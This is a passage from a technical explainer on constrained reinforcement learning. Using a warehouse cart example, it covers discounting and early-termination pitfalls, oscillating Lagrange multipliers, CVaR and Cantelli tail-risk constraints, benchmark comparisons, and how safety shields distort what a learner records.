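Training could find such a policy because late costs hardly affect the multiplier. Suppose the aisles are empty at the start of each episode and fill up after 40 seconds. Even if the cart spends every step from then on within a metre of somebody, its discounted cost is about 1.8, so the multiplier stays at zero and the cart drives through the crowd without penalty. Postponing a close pass gives no advantage in itself if reward and cost have the same discount factor, because delay shrinks both equally, but it does if the builders discount cost more steeply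 than reward.

To catch this, builders can log each episode's undiscounted cost alongside its discounted cost, and plot the average cost at each time step across episodes. The warning signs are an undiscounted total that climbs while the discounted total stays within the limit, and an average cost that rises towards the end of the episode.

The simplest correction is to drop the discount from the constraint. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) updates the multiplier with the undiscounted cost of the episode, which is possible because its episodes have a fixed maximum length. A late cost then raises the multiplier as much as an early one. If a system runs indefinitely, builders can constrain the long-run average cost per step, as Zheng and Ratliff do, so that every step has equal weight.

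### Episodes that end early

The total also stops growing when the episode ends. Suppose a badly driven cart is within a metre of someone on one step in ten. Over a full episode of 1,000 steps, its cost is 100. If it trips an emergency stop that ends the episode after 250 steps, its cost is 25 and it meets the budget. If staff restart it and each new episode goes the same way, the cart still has a total cost of 100 over 1,000 steps of operation, and it has also made four emergency stops.

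Training can push a policy towards getting itself stopped. With a multiplier of $\lambda$, the value of continuing is the expected sum of $r_t - \lambda c_t over the remaining steps, and the value of stopping is zero. When $\lambda$ is high enough to make that sum negative, the policy scores better by getting itself stopped than by continuing. Careful driving might score better still, but it is harder to learn than crashing into a shelf.

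In the logs, episode length falls along with cost per episode, while cost per step stays level or rises. Builders can correct the incentive by adding a cost for stopping or for the steps the episode didn't complete. In any case, they should report cost per hour of operation. They should treat episodes that end at a time limit separately, because the learner doesn't avoid any cost by running out of time.

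Designers can also end episodes on purpose. Sun and colleagues convert the CMDP into an early-terminated MDP, which has no budget constraint. When the accumulated cost exceeds the budget, the episode ends and the agent receives a final reward $r_e$, usually a negative one. The agent also loses any reward it could have earned later in the episode.

They prove that the converted problem has the same best policy as the original if $r_e$ is low enough. How low depends on how much reward the agent can collect before the cut-off. If the best compliant policy has a return of 10 and a reckless one can collect 22 before it exhausts the budget, $r_e$ has to be below −12, or the reckless policy's return will be at least as high.

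The proof covers deterministic environments and actions, where a policy has the same cost in every episode, so a limit on the average cost also limits the cost of each episode. When the environment or actions are random, the conversion works more like a budget for each episode, which is stricter than the CMDP's average budget. For example, the mixture of A and B satisfies the average budget, but early termination would cut off every B episode soon after its cost passed 25.

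Under such a cut-off, the best action depends on how much of the budget is left. A cart that has used 2 of its 25 units could enter a crowded crossing, but one that has used 24 should wait. Sun and colleagues therefore describe adding the remaining budget and time to the policy's inputs. In their main experiments, they instead ended the episode at the first cost of any size. On a navigation task with a simulated car, this rule led to lower cost and higher reward than tracking the budget did.

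They also tested a maze with lava, where any contact counts as failure. On the hard version, their method succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, PPO-Lagrangian in 1 and CPO in none. Early termination confines a learner to a small part of the environment, so they also gave theirs a memory of its recent steps. The higher success rate therefore can't be credited to early termination alone.

The final reward also needs tuning. In their navigation tasks, lower values of $r_e$ reduced both cost and return. They warn that a very low value can make the policy too conservative, although the theorem only requires the value to be low enough.

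Ending the episode at the first cost has another drawback, which they illustrate with an agent that starts inside a ring of costly ground. The agent must cross the ring to reach its goal, and its budget allows one crossing. If every crossing ends the episode, the agent never learns what to do on the other side. A warehouse cart trained this way would get no practice at backing away from a person it had come too close to, when competent driving matters most.

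### A multiplier that swings

So far the examples have assumed that training settles, and often it doesn't. Take A and B again, with a step size $\eta$ of 0.001 and a learner that always finds the best policy for the current price. If the multiplier starts at 0.19, training goes round in a circle:

| Update | Multiplier before | Policy | Cost per episode | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
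| 1 | 0.190 | B | 100 | 0.265 |
| 2 | 0.265 | A | 0 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 0.240 | A | 0 | 0.215 |
| 4 | 0.215 | A | 0 | 0.190 |

The average cost over the cycle is 25 and the average return is 15, the same as for the best mixture. But every policy in the table is either reckless or timid, and none is that mixture, so the policy the builders get depends on when they stop training. If they stop at the wrong moment, they get B, which has a cost of 100 in every episode.

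A neural network changes more gradually than this, but the delay remains. The multiplier keeps rising as long as cost is above the budget, so it peaks when cost has fallen back to the budget. By then the multiplier is too high, and cost keeps falling. Stooke and colleagues point out that this is how an integral controller, which reacts only to accumulated error, behaves. In the training log, cost and the multiplier both oscillate, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind.

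They saw oscillation, or overshoot followed by slow settling, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. Convergence proofs relied on changing the multiplier more slowly than the policy, which allows many violations before the multiplier takes effect.

Making the multiplier update faster removed the oscillation, but at high speeds it also lowered the return, because the multiplier jumped between extremes and the policy had little chance to learn the task. The remedy was to add a proportional term, which responds to the current excess cost, and a derivative term, which responds to a rise in cost before it reaches the limit. If $p$ is the share of B episodes, the proportional term raises the multiplier as soon as $p$ exceeds 0.25, without waiting for the excess to accumulate, and this damps the oscillation.

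In a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, the proportional term damped the oscillation at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 while keeping a good return. The derivative term removed the overshoot. Stooke and colleagues measured safety during training by adding up only the cost above the limit, so a later period below the limit could not cancel it.

Much of the theory before 2024 allowed such cancellation. Theorists measure a learner by its regret, the total shortfall from the best compliant policy over training. For their Lagrangian algorithms, Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed total, in which excess caution in some episodes offsets violations in others. They did bound the violations alone for algorithms based on linear programming. Müller and colleagues note that a learner that alternates between violations and excess caution can have zero regret by the signed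 measure and be unsafe in every second episode.

A related weakness affects the final policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that standard guarantees typically apply to a mixture of all the policies produced during training. To use the mixture, the builders would have to store every policy and pick one at random. In the cycle above, they would pick B a quarter of the time. If they draw once and install the result, the guarantee covers only the average over all possible draws, so it doesn't protect a warehouse that gets B. In practice, people skip the draw and install the last policy, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The experiments in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) include a standard method whose last policy breaks the constraint for this reason.

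Regularisation can make the last policy itself converge. Müller and colleagues add a bonus for randomness in the policy, so that it shifts smoothly between A and B as the price changes. They also shrink the multiplier slightly at each update:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; (1-\eta\tau)\lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\bigr)$$

Here $\tau$ sets the strength of the regularisation. (Their version also caps the multiplier.) Because of the shrinkage, the cost slightly exceeds the budget, by $\tau\lambda$, when the multiplier stops changing. With $\tau = 1$, the cart's cost would settle at about 25.2. Builders can allow for this by setting the limit slightly lower.

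The proofs by Müller and colleagues apply to environments small enough to list every state in a table. Lu and colleagues extend such guarantees to a simple class of policies computed from fixed features, and show the contrast with a standard method on a two-action problem. Neither result covers the deep networks that robots use, for which the evidence is experimental. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports less oscillation with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognised problem, even with a single multiplier.

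Builders can miss the oscillation if they look only at curves averaged over several training runs, because the runs swing at different times and their average can be nearly flat. It is better to plot each run separately and count how many of its policies exceeded the budget. Choosing the saved policy with the lowest measured cost is a reasonable precaution, but that measurement may be low by chance, so the policy should be tested on new episodes before anyone relies on the number.

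A steady multiplier doesn't spread cost evenly across episodes. If regularisation works perfectly on the two-policy example, training ends with one stable policy that uses B in about a quarter of its episodes, each at a cost of 100. Preventing this requires a different constraint, such as a per-episode budget or a limit on CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes.

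## Limiting the worst episodes

To rule out a mixture like that of policies A and B, the cart's builders have to limit something other than the average cost. They have several options, and the stricter ones usually lower the return more.

### From the mean to the tail

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst tenth. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) illustrates it with a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. The policy's mean cost is 10, but its CVaR over the worst tenth is 100. With a budget of 25, the policy meets a limit on mean cost, but its CVaR is four times the budget.

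If $C$ is the total cost of an episode and $\alpha$ is the share of episodes that counts as the worst, the constraint is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{0}^{\alpha} q(u)\,\mathrm{d}u \;\le\; d$$

where $q(u)$ is the cost that only a share $u$ of episodes exceed. With 100 test episodes and $\alpha = 0.1$, this just means averaging the ten most expensive. A policy that meets the limit also meets the mean budget, because the worst tenth costs at least as much as the average episode. Single episodes can still go over. Nine of the worst ten could cost 10 each and the last one 160.

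Papers use different names and subscripts for this quantity. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* also gives the finance term, expected shortfall. Tetteh and Fleming write the worst tenth as CVaR with subscript 0.1, while Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, use the subscript 0.95 for the worst twentieth. Readers comparing results need to check which convention each paper uses.

A weaker option is to limit how often an episode exceeds the budget:

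$$P(C > d) \le \alpha$$

This is a value-at-risk (VaR) constraint. It doesn't limit how far those episodes exceed the budget. The policy with ten bad episodes in 100 passes at $\alpha = 0.1$, and it would still pass if each of the ten had a cost of 240. Its mean cost would then be 24, which is also within the mean budget.

CVaR doesn't have this gap, but it is hard to train on. Learners usually compute it as

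$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \min_{\eta}\left(\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\bigr]\right)$$

The best $\eta$ is the cost at which the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes begins, so only episodes with costs above it affect the second term. At $\alpha = 0.02$, that is about two episodes in every hundred, and the learner has to estimate how to change the policy from those two.

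Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, get round this by using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost, which they can estimate from all the episodes. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance. When $\mu < d$,

$$P(C > d) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (d-\mu)^2}$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\alpha$ and rearranging gives

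$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}} \;\le\; d$$

The square root is 3 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 7 for $\alpha = 0.02$, so in the second case the mean has to be at least seven standard deviations below the budget. Any policy that satisfies this constraint also satisfies the CVaR limit for the same $\alpha$, and any policy that satisfies the CVaR limit also satisfies the VaR limit.

The Cantelli constraint is conservative because it assumes the worst distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. The policy with ten bad episodes has that worst-case distribution. Its standard deviation is 30, so the left-hand side is $10 + 3 \times 30 = 100$, the same as its CVaR. But a cart with a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 25 in the other half fails the constraint, because the left-hand side is 50, even though it never exceeds the budget.

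The strictest promise is that no episode ever exceeds the budget:

$$P(C \le d) = 1$$

Setting $d = 0$ forbids every violation. A mean budget of zero is equivalent, since costs that can't be negative average zero only if they are all zero. Training with a limit of zero doesn't guarantee that the policy will meet it, and He and colleagues still saw violations when they tried. In a warehouse, zero cost may also be impossible, because even a parked cart incurs a cost when somebody walks up to it.

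For the cart's mixture of policy A (return 10, cost 0) and policy B (return 30, cost 100), the limits work out as follows:

| Limit, with a budget of 25 | Largest share of episodes using B | Return of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25% | 15 |
| VaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 10% | 12 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 2.5% | 10.5 |
| Cantelli, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.66% | 10.1 |
| Certainty | 0% | 10 |

Policy C, which has a cost of 25 in every episode and a return of 14, satisfies all five. The mixture still beats it under the mean budget, but C is the better choice under the CVaR limit, so the learner no longer gains by concentrating its cost in a few bad episodes. The VaR limit is easier to exploit, because the cart could use B in a tenth of its episodes and C in the rest, for a mean return of 15.6 and a mean cost of 32.5.

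CVaR has a milder version of the same problem because it is also an average. A limit of 25 on the worst tenth of episodes allows one episode in 40 to have a cost of 100, or one in 400 to have a cost of 1,000.

### Carrying the remaining budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim for certainty by giving the policy its remaining budget as an input. Sun and colleagues described a similar input for episodes that end when the budget runs out. In Sauté RL, the episode continues, but the reward changes. Without discounting, the remaining fraction $z_t$ of the budget follows

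$$z_0 = 1, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - \frac{c_t}{d}$$

The learner receives the ordinary reward while $z_t \ge 0$ and a fixed penalty at every step once $z_t$ falls below zero. Sootla and colleagues prove that, if the penalty is infinite and some policy can avoid it, the best policy for the changed reward is also the best among those that never exceed the budget.

Real training needs a finite penalty, and a policy may get a higher expected return by risking it. Suppose a shortcut earns the cart one extra unit of return but takes it over budget one time in 1,000, for a total penalty of 200. The expected penalty is 0.2, less than the gain, so the cart takes the shortcut. A fixed penalty also stays the same whatever the cart does after the budget is gone. The cart then has no incentive to avoid further harm, and an episode with a cost of 26 can turn into one with a cost of 1,000. Builders could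 reduce this danger by continuing to penalize cost after the budget runs out.

The experiments used five training runs per method and mostly 100 test episodes per policy. On a pendulum swing-up task, Sauté RL kept every test episode within budget with each of three learning algorithms. Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms went over budget in some episodes, as did CPO. On a double pendulum, methods whose budget applied to the average across episodes learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and safety from others. That environment was deterministic, so differences in starting position were enough to make these methods use the budget unevenly.

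When Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from the policy's inputs on the double pendulum, the policy became overcautious and left much of the budget unused. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but the number rose again at values of 10,000 and above, which they attribute to numerical problems.

In Safety Gym, a few episodes still exceeded the budget. Lagrangian methods and CPO exceeded it regularly, but this comparison is less informative than it seems. The budget was the average cost of an unconstrained policy, so methods that limit average cost hardly had to reduce it. A CVaR limit also left a significant number of episodes over budget.

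A single Sauté RL policy can serve several budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and these worked at particular budgets without retraining. However, the method doesn't prevent violations during training.

### Worst-tenth costs of standard algorithms

Tetteh and Fleming measured the cost of the worst episodes under five standard algorithms that limit mean cost. They used three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, in which a simple robot drives to goals (PointGoal1 and the harder PointGoal2) or presses buttons (PointButton1). The cost budget was 25 over 1,000 steps. They tested each trained policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and called it tail-safe if its worst ten episodes had an average cost of no more than 25.

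| Task | Algorithm | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Multiple of budget | Return | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 4 |
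| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 1 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 5.2 | 2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 3 |

The worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. However, eight of the nine entries also exceeded the budget on average, with mean costs of 47 to 87. Those eight are ordinary violations, visible in the mean, so they are poor evidence that learners exploit an average.

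CPO on PointGoal1 is the only entry that was safe on average but unsafe in the tail. Its mean cost was 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, so that tenth accounted for roughly 73% of the total cost. In the cart's mixture, the extra return comes from the high-cost episodes. CPO's return was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best algorithms, so its result looks more like poor training than a use of the cost budget to gain return. Also, 19 is an average over three training runs, and a single run may have been over the limit.

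Two similar cases appear in a later comparison, on a task where the robot has to push an object (PointPush1). SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a worst tenth of 76, and the authors' own method had a mean of 20 and a worst tenth of 204. Both had a return of about zero. In the second case, practically all the cost fell in the worst tenth. (The paper puts the ratio of tail to mean at 10.2, but for a worst tenth it cannot exceed 10. The excess comes from rounding.)

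### What happened when the constraints were tightened

Tetteh and Fleming then tested whether stronger constraints could bring the cost of the worst episodes under 25. They used 38 single training runs from four families of methods, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1.

Thirteen runs used a network that predicted whether a state would lead to a violation. Some of these let the policy pursue reward in states the network rated as safe and made it reduce predicted violations everywhere else. Four runs included the remaining budget in the policy's input, as in Sauté RL. Twelve adjusted the multiplier according to the tail of recent episode costs instead of the mean. The last nine predicted a distribution of future costs for each state and action, and penalised actions according to its upper end.

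In all four families of methods, return fell towards zero as the penalty on cost increased, but cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and often rose. On PointButton1 it stayed between 200 and 420. Among the methods with a multiplier, return was high only in settings that kept the multiplier near zero, and the mean costs in those settings were far above the budget.

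A robot that achieves nothing can still have a high cost if it drifts into a hazard and stays there, because it incurs cost at every step. In the paper's plots of the costliest navigation episodes, violations build up over long stretches, which is consistent with this.

These failures don't prove that the tasks are impossible. Each configuration had only one training run, and the standard tests after training cover 17 policies on PointGoal1, including an unconstrained one. The runs with a tail-driven multiplier also had a very noisy signal to learn from, because they used the worst tenth of the last ten training episodes, which is a single episode. AutoCost, He and colleagues' method of searching for an added cost, did reach zero violations in four Safety Gym environments, though with a lower return.

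The failure of the remaining-budget runs also seems to contradict the results of Sootla and colleagues. A likely reason is that Tetteh and Fleming set a stricter budget. Sootla and colleagues allowed as much cost as an unconstrained policy incurred on average, while Tetteh and Fleming allowed about half the cost that the high-return policies incurred on PointGoal1.

### Safe tails in the running tasks

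The results were much better in the speed-limited velocity tasks. Tetteh and Fleming used a method they call OQ-SAC, which explores actions that look promising and penalises the upper end of the predicted cost. They also tested it with each of these features removed. On the two tasks where the standard algorithms had the worst tails, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the averages over three training runs were:

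| Method | HalfCheetah: return | HalfCheetah: worst tenth | Hopper: return | Hopper: worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3,255 | 597 | 1,164 | 97 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,146 | 581 | 517 | 18 |
| OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| OQ-SAC, penalising mean cost | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
| OQ-SAC, without the exploration step | 2,908 | 0 | 1,162 | 5.4 |

All three versions of OQ-SAC were tail-safe in every run. On HalfCheetah they kept around 90% of the standard algorithms' return, though the full version had half as much training there as the others. On Hopper the two reduced versions lost no return. The version that penalised mean cost did as well as the one that penalised the tail, so the tail penalty wasn't necessary. All the versions used a fixed multiplier chosen for each task, and the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

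Lowering the mean budget during training sometimes made agents tail-safe too. With a target of 10 instead of 25, SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on HalfCheetah with a return of 1,693. With a target of 5 on Hopper, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian were both tail-safe, with returns of 1,000 and 1,319. No tested target made PPO-Lagrangian tail-safe on HalfCheetah. Each result comes from a single training run.

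There is a simple reason why a lower target helps. Costs can't be negative, so the worst share of episodes can't account for more than the total:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}$$

A policy with a true mean cost of at most 2.5 therefore averages at most 25 over its worst tenth of episodes. Builders can try setting this lower target with any existing constrained algorithm. The protection holds only if the policy meets the lower target, and most of the navigation policies didn't meet even the original one.

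Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. Over 200 test episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every HalfCheetah episode and in 99.5% of episodes on Walker2d, another running task, with median returns above 2,900. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, only 7% of its test episodes were both safe and high in return.

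This describes the difference well but explains less than it seems to. If the worst tenth of episodes has an average cost of at most 25, at least 90% of episodes must be within budget. A tail-safe policy with a high return will therefore nearly always have frequent safe, high-return episodes. Builders would like to know beforehand whether their task allows such a policy. The paper raises the possibility that hazards in the navigation tasks lie where the robot has to go. In the running tasks, the robot can avoid the cost by running a little more slowly.

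The paper varies the number of hazards in PointGoal1 to test their effect. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27, while cost in the worst tenth of episodes was 41, 82 and 177 respectively. With sixteen, return fell to 6.8 and the worst-tenth cost reached 397. The run with two hazards didn't fit this pattern, with a return of −0.4 and a worst-tenth cost of 116. Each setting had one training run, and none was tail-safe. The multiplier stayed at 0.06, so a higher one might have made the single-hazard run tail-safe. The paper acknowledges that the effect of the cost structure can't be separated from other differences between running and navigation.

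### Results for the Cantelli constraint

Tangri and Calliess tested their method, Canary, with the requirement that at most 2% of episodes exceed the cost limit. They used three environments. EcoAnt, with a cost limit of 150, has a four-legged robot that runs on a limited battery. PointGoal, with a limit of 100, is their own version of PointGoal1. IcyLake, with a limit of 5.5, is a small grid in which each visit to an icy tile adds 1 to the cost. They trained each method 30 times and averaged its results over the second half of training.

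| Environment | Method | Episodes over the limit | Training runs within 2% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | PPO, unconstrained | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| EcoAnt | CPO on the violation rate | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CPO on CVaR | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| PointGoal | PPO, unconstrained | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO on the violation rate | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
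| PointGoal | CPO on CVaR | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| IcyLake | PPO, unconstrained | 30.8% | 0% | 1.00 |
| IcyLake | CPO on the violation rate | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CPO on CVaR | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate in every environment, although CPO with a CVaR limit matched its reliability on PointGoal. A fifth method, PPO with a CVaR penalty, did worse and exceeded the limit in 35% of episodes on IcyLake, even after a search over its settings.

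Canary kept only about 6% of the unconstrained return on EcoAnt and PointGoal. On EcoAnt, CPO on the violation rate earned two and a half times Canary's return but exceeded the limit in 3% of episodes. Builders who must stay below 2% can't use that policy, but those who chose 2% as a round number might reconsider the threshold.

Much of the loss arises because the inequality is conservative. In a separate test on IcyLake with 500 training runs, Canary's violation rates settled at between a quarter and a half of each threshold tested. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, the trained policies did not meet the Cantelli constraint, which requires a gap of seven standard deviations between the mean and the limit. The median gaps were 6.1 and 5.0. For those gaps, the inequality guarantees violation rates of at most about 2.6% and 3.8%, so the claim that these policies stay below 2% depends on the measured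 rates.

The same numbers show why it is risky to assume that costs follow a normal distribution. With those gaps, a normal distribution would give violation rates of around one in a billion and one in ten million. The actual rates were about two million and 30,000 times higher, respectively. For the policy with ten bad episodes in 100, the normal formula gives a CVaR of about 63 for the worst tenth, but the actual value is 100.

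WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), a well-known tail method, has a version that assumes costs are normally distributed. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests, this version was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Ant, but the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 34 on Walker2d and 180 on Hopper. The normal assumption may have contributed to those results, though the tests don't isolate its effect.

Tangri and Calliess also prove that estimates of their constraint vary less than estimates of CVaR when the threshold is strict. In a batch of $N$ episodes, about $\alpha N$ inform the CVaR estimate, while every episode with a cost above zero informs the mean and variance. This advantage disappears when costs are rare. If a cart comes near people in only one episode in a hundred, Canary has as few informative episodes as the other methods. If a batch contains no serious accident, the estimated mean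 and variance will also be small.

Hou and colleagues avoid the noise differently, by training five networks to predict cost and penalising actions on which the predictions disagree. Across 175 training runs on five tasks, no competing method had both a higher return and a lower CVaR than theirs on any task. However, the costs were artificial, consisting of a small cost for large actions and an occasional spike when the observed values were large. The penalty also has no effect when the multiplier on mean cost is zero, which can happen when a policy is well within its mean budget but still occasionally incurs dangerously high costs. They state that the method gives no safety guarantee.

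### Measuring a tail

A test of 100 episodes puts only ten in the worst tenth, so the estimate is rough. From the variance that Tangri and Calliess derive for CVaR, its standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{s^2 + (1-\alpha)\,m^2}{\alpha N}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the costs within the tail and $m$ is the difference between the tail's average and the cost at which it begins. Suppose the cart's worst tenth begins at a cost of 50 and averages 110, with a standard deviation of 60. After 100 episodes the standard error is 26, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 60 and 160. With 1,000 episodes it is about 8, and getting it down to 5 takes about 2,700. Dividing 60 by the square root of ten would give 19, which is too low because it ignores the chance involved in where the tail begins.

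The estimate also tends to be too low. For the policy with a 10% chance of a cost of 100, about 45% of 100-episode tests contain fewer than ten bad episodes. The estimated CVaR averages 88 over many such tests and never exceeds the true value of 100.

A test of 100 episodes has a 61% chance of missing an accident that happens once in 200 episodes on average. If none of the 100 episodes exceeds the budget, builders can be 95% confident only that the true rate of exceeding it is below about 3%. The same caution applies to the pendulum results for Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues describe as safety with probability one.

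Results should be reported separately for each training run, because the builders will install one policy, not an average of several. On Walker2d, OQ-SAC's worst tenth of episodes averaged 10.7 over five runs, but one run was at 28.3. On Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian averaged 18 but had at least one run above 25. Tetteh and Fleming therefore count a method as safe on a task only if every run is safe.

Cost figures also need to be read alongside the return, because low costs alone can make a failed run look successful. On Ant, WCSAC had a worst-tenth cost of 4.5 but a return of −683, while OQ-SAC reached a return of 2,656 with an even lower worst-tenth cost. In another run on Ant, OQ-SAC with a multiplier that adjusted during training ended with a worst-tenth cost of 6.1 and a return of −628.

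The share of episodes within budget can also mislead. In the PointGoal1 run with two hazards, 94% of episodes were within budget, but the robot achieved nothing, and the other 6% had an average cost of around 180 or more. Plotting each episode as a point, with return on one axis and cost on the other, makes such cases easy to see. For the cart, the builders should add a parked cart to the plot as a baseline. If the trained policy delivers barely more parcels than the parked cart, its low cost isn't evidence that it can drive safely.

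## What the learner is taught when a shield steps in

A limit on cost, whether on the mean or on the worst episodes, lets the policy choose every action. A shield replaces some of those actions, which changes the experience the policy learns from. Suppose the cart's post-posed shield replaces "forward" with "brake" whenever driving on could hit somebody. The cart then never hits anyone in training, so the learner has no collisions to learn from, only examples in which it proposed "forward" and the cart stopped.

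### The filtered decision process

One way to describe this is to treat the shield as part of the environment. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the shield executes when the policy proposes action $a$ in state $s$. If the shield allows $a$, then $\phi(s,a) = a$. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define a filtered decision process with

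$$P_\phi(s'\mid s,a) = P(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a))$$

where $P$ gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ and $r$ is the reward. A proposed action therefore has the consequences of the executed action. The filtered process is still an ordinary Markov decision process, so builders can train in it with an unmodified learning algorithm.

### The tie between "forward" and "brake"

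Let $Q_\phi(s,a)$ be the expected return from proposing $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Near a person, the shield turns "forward" into "brake", so both proposals lead to the same next state and the same reward:

$$Q_\phi(s,\text{forward}) = Q_\phi(s,\text{brake})$$

Suppose braking there is worth 5, and driving on without a shield is worth −100 because it ends in a collision. With the shield, both proposals are worth 5 because either one leads to braking, so the policy won't learn to prefer "brake" however long it trains.

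A neural network also uses the same weights in every state. Training makes "forward" more likely in empty aisles, where it is usually the best action. This may also make "forward" more likely near people, and nothing in the cart's experience counteracts that.

The tie matters less if the cart has a better option. If steering round the person is worth 6, training favours steering over both "forward" and "brake". The policy lacks a reason to avoid the blocked action only when the replacement is the best action available. This is awkward for shield design, because the less reward a correction takes away, the less the policy learns to avoid needing it. The cart learns to keep away from people if each emergency stop delays it by ten seconds, but it learns very little if the shield slows it just enough.

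In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study shields that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. They use the term "action aliasing" for cases where different unsafe actions are replaced with the same safe one. For example, if a cart's action is its speed and the shield caps it at 0.5 metres per second near people, proposals of 0.6 and 3 both become 0.5. Both proposals earn the same return, so the learner can't tell which was further over the limit.

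They compare two designs. The first keeps the shield in the environment, where the critic, a network that estimates returns, has to learn from data that the return stops changing above the cap. The second makes the shield the last layer of the policy, so the learner can calculate how the executed action responds to the proposed one. For the cart, this layer is $\min(v, 0.5)$, where $v$ is the proposed speed. Above the cap its slope is zero, so the calculation gives the learner no direction in which to change $v$. If the action also includes a steering angle that the shield leaves alone, the policy can still learn to steer, but it can't learn that its proposed speed is too high.

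In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, the tie was more harmful in the second design. With suitable remedies, such as a training penalty on the distance between the proposed and executed actions, that design could match or beat an improved version of the first.

### Which action the learner records

When a shield replaces the learner's action, the builders have to decide whether the learner records the action it proposed or the one the shield substituted. The effect of this choice depends on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms such as PPO learn from actions recently chosen by the current policy, while off-policy algorithms such as SAC (soft actor-critic) can also learn from stored actions chosen by older policies.

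Recording the proposed action is correct for the filtered process. An on-policy learner makes an action more likely if it did better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it did worse. "Forward" and "brake" do equally well, so on average the update favours neither. An off-policy learner estimates the value of "forward" as 5, which is right as long as the shield stays on.

Recording the executed action causes a problem for off-policy learners, even though it accurately reflects that the cart braked. Suppose the critic has learned from empty aisles that "forward" is valuable, and estimates its value near a person at 9. The policy proposes "forward", the shield brakes, and the learner updates its estimate for "brake" to 5. The estimate for "forward" stays at 9 because no record near a person contains that action. Normally, the learner would correct an overestimate by trying the action,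 but here the shield prevents it from doing so.

The error can also spread to earlier states, because many off-policy algorithms estimate a state's value from the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the state just before the cart meets the person then contributes about 8.9 instead of 4.95, so training can teach the cart to move towards people. Builders can prevent this by passing the next action through the shield before looking up its value.

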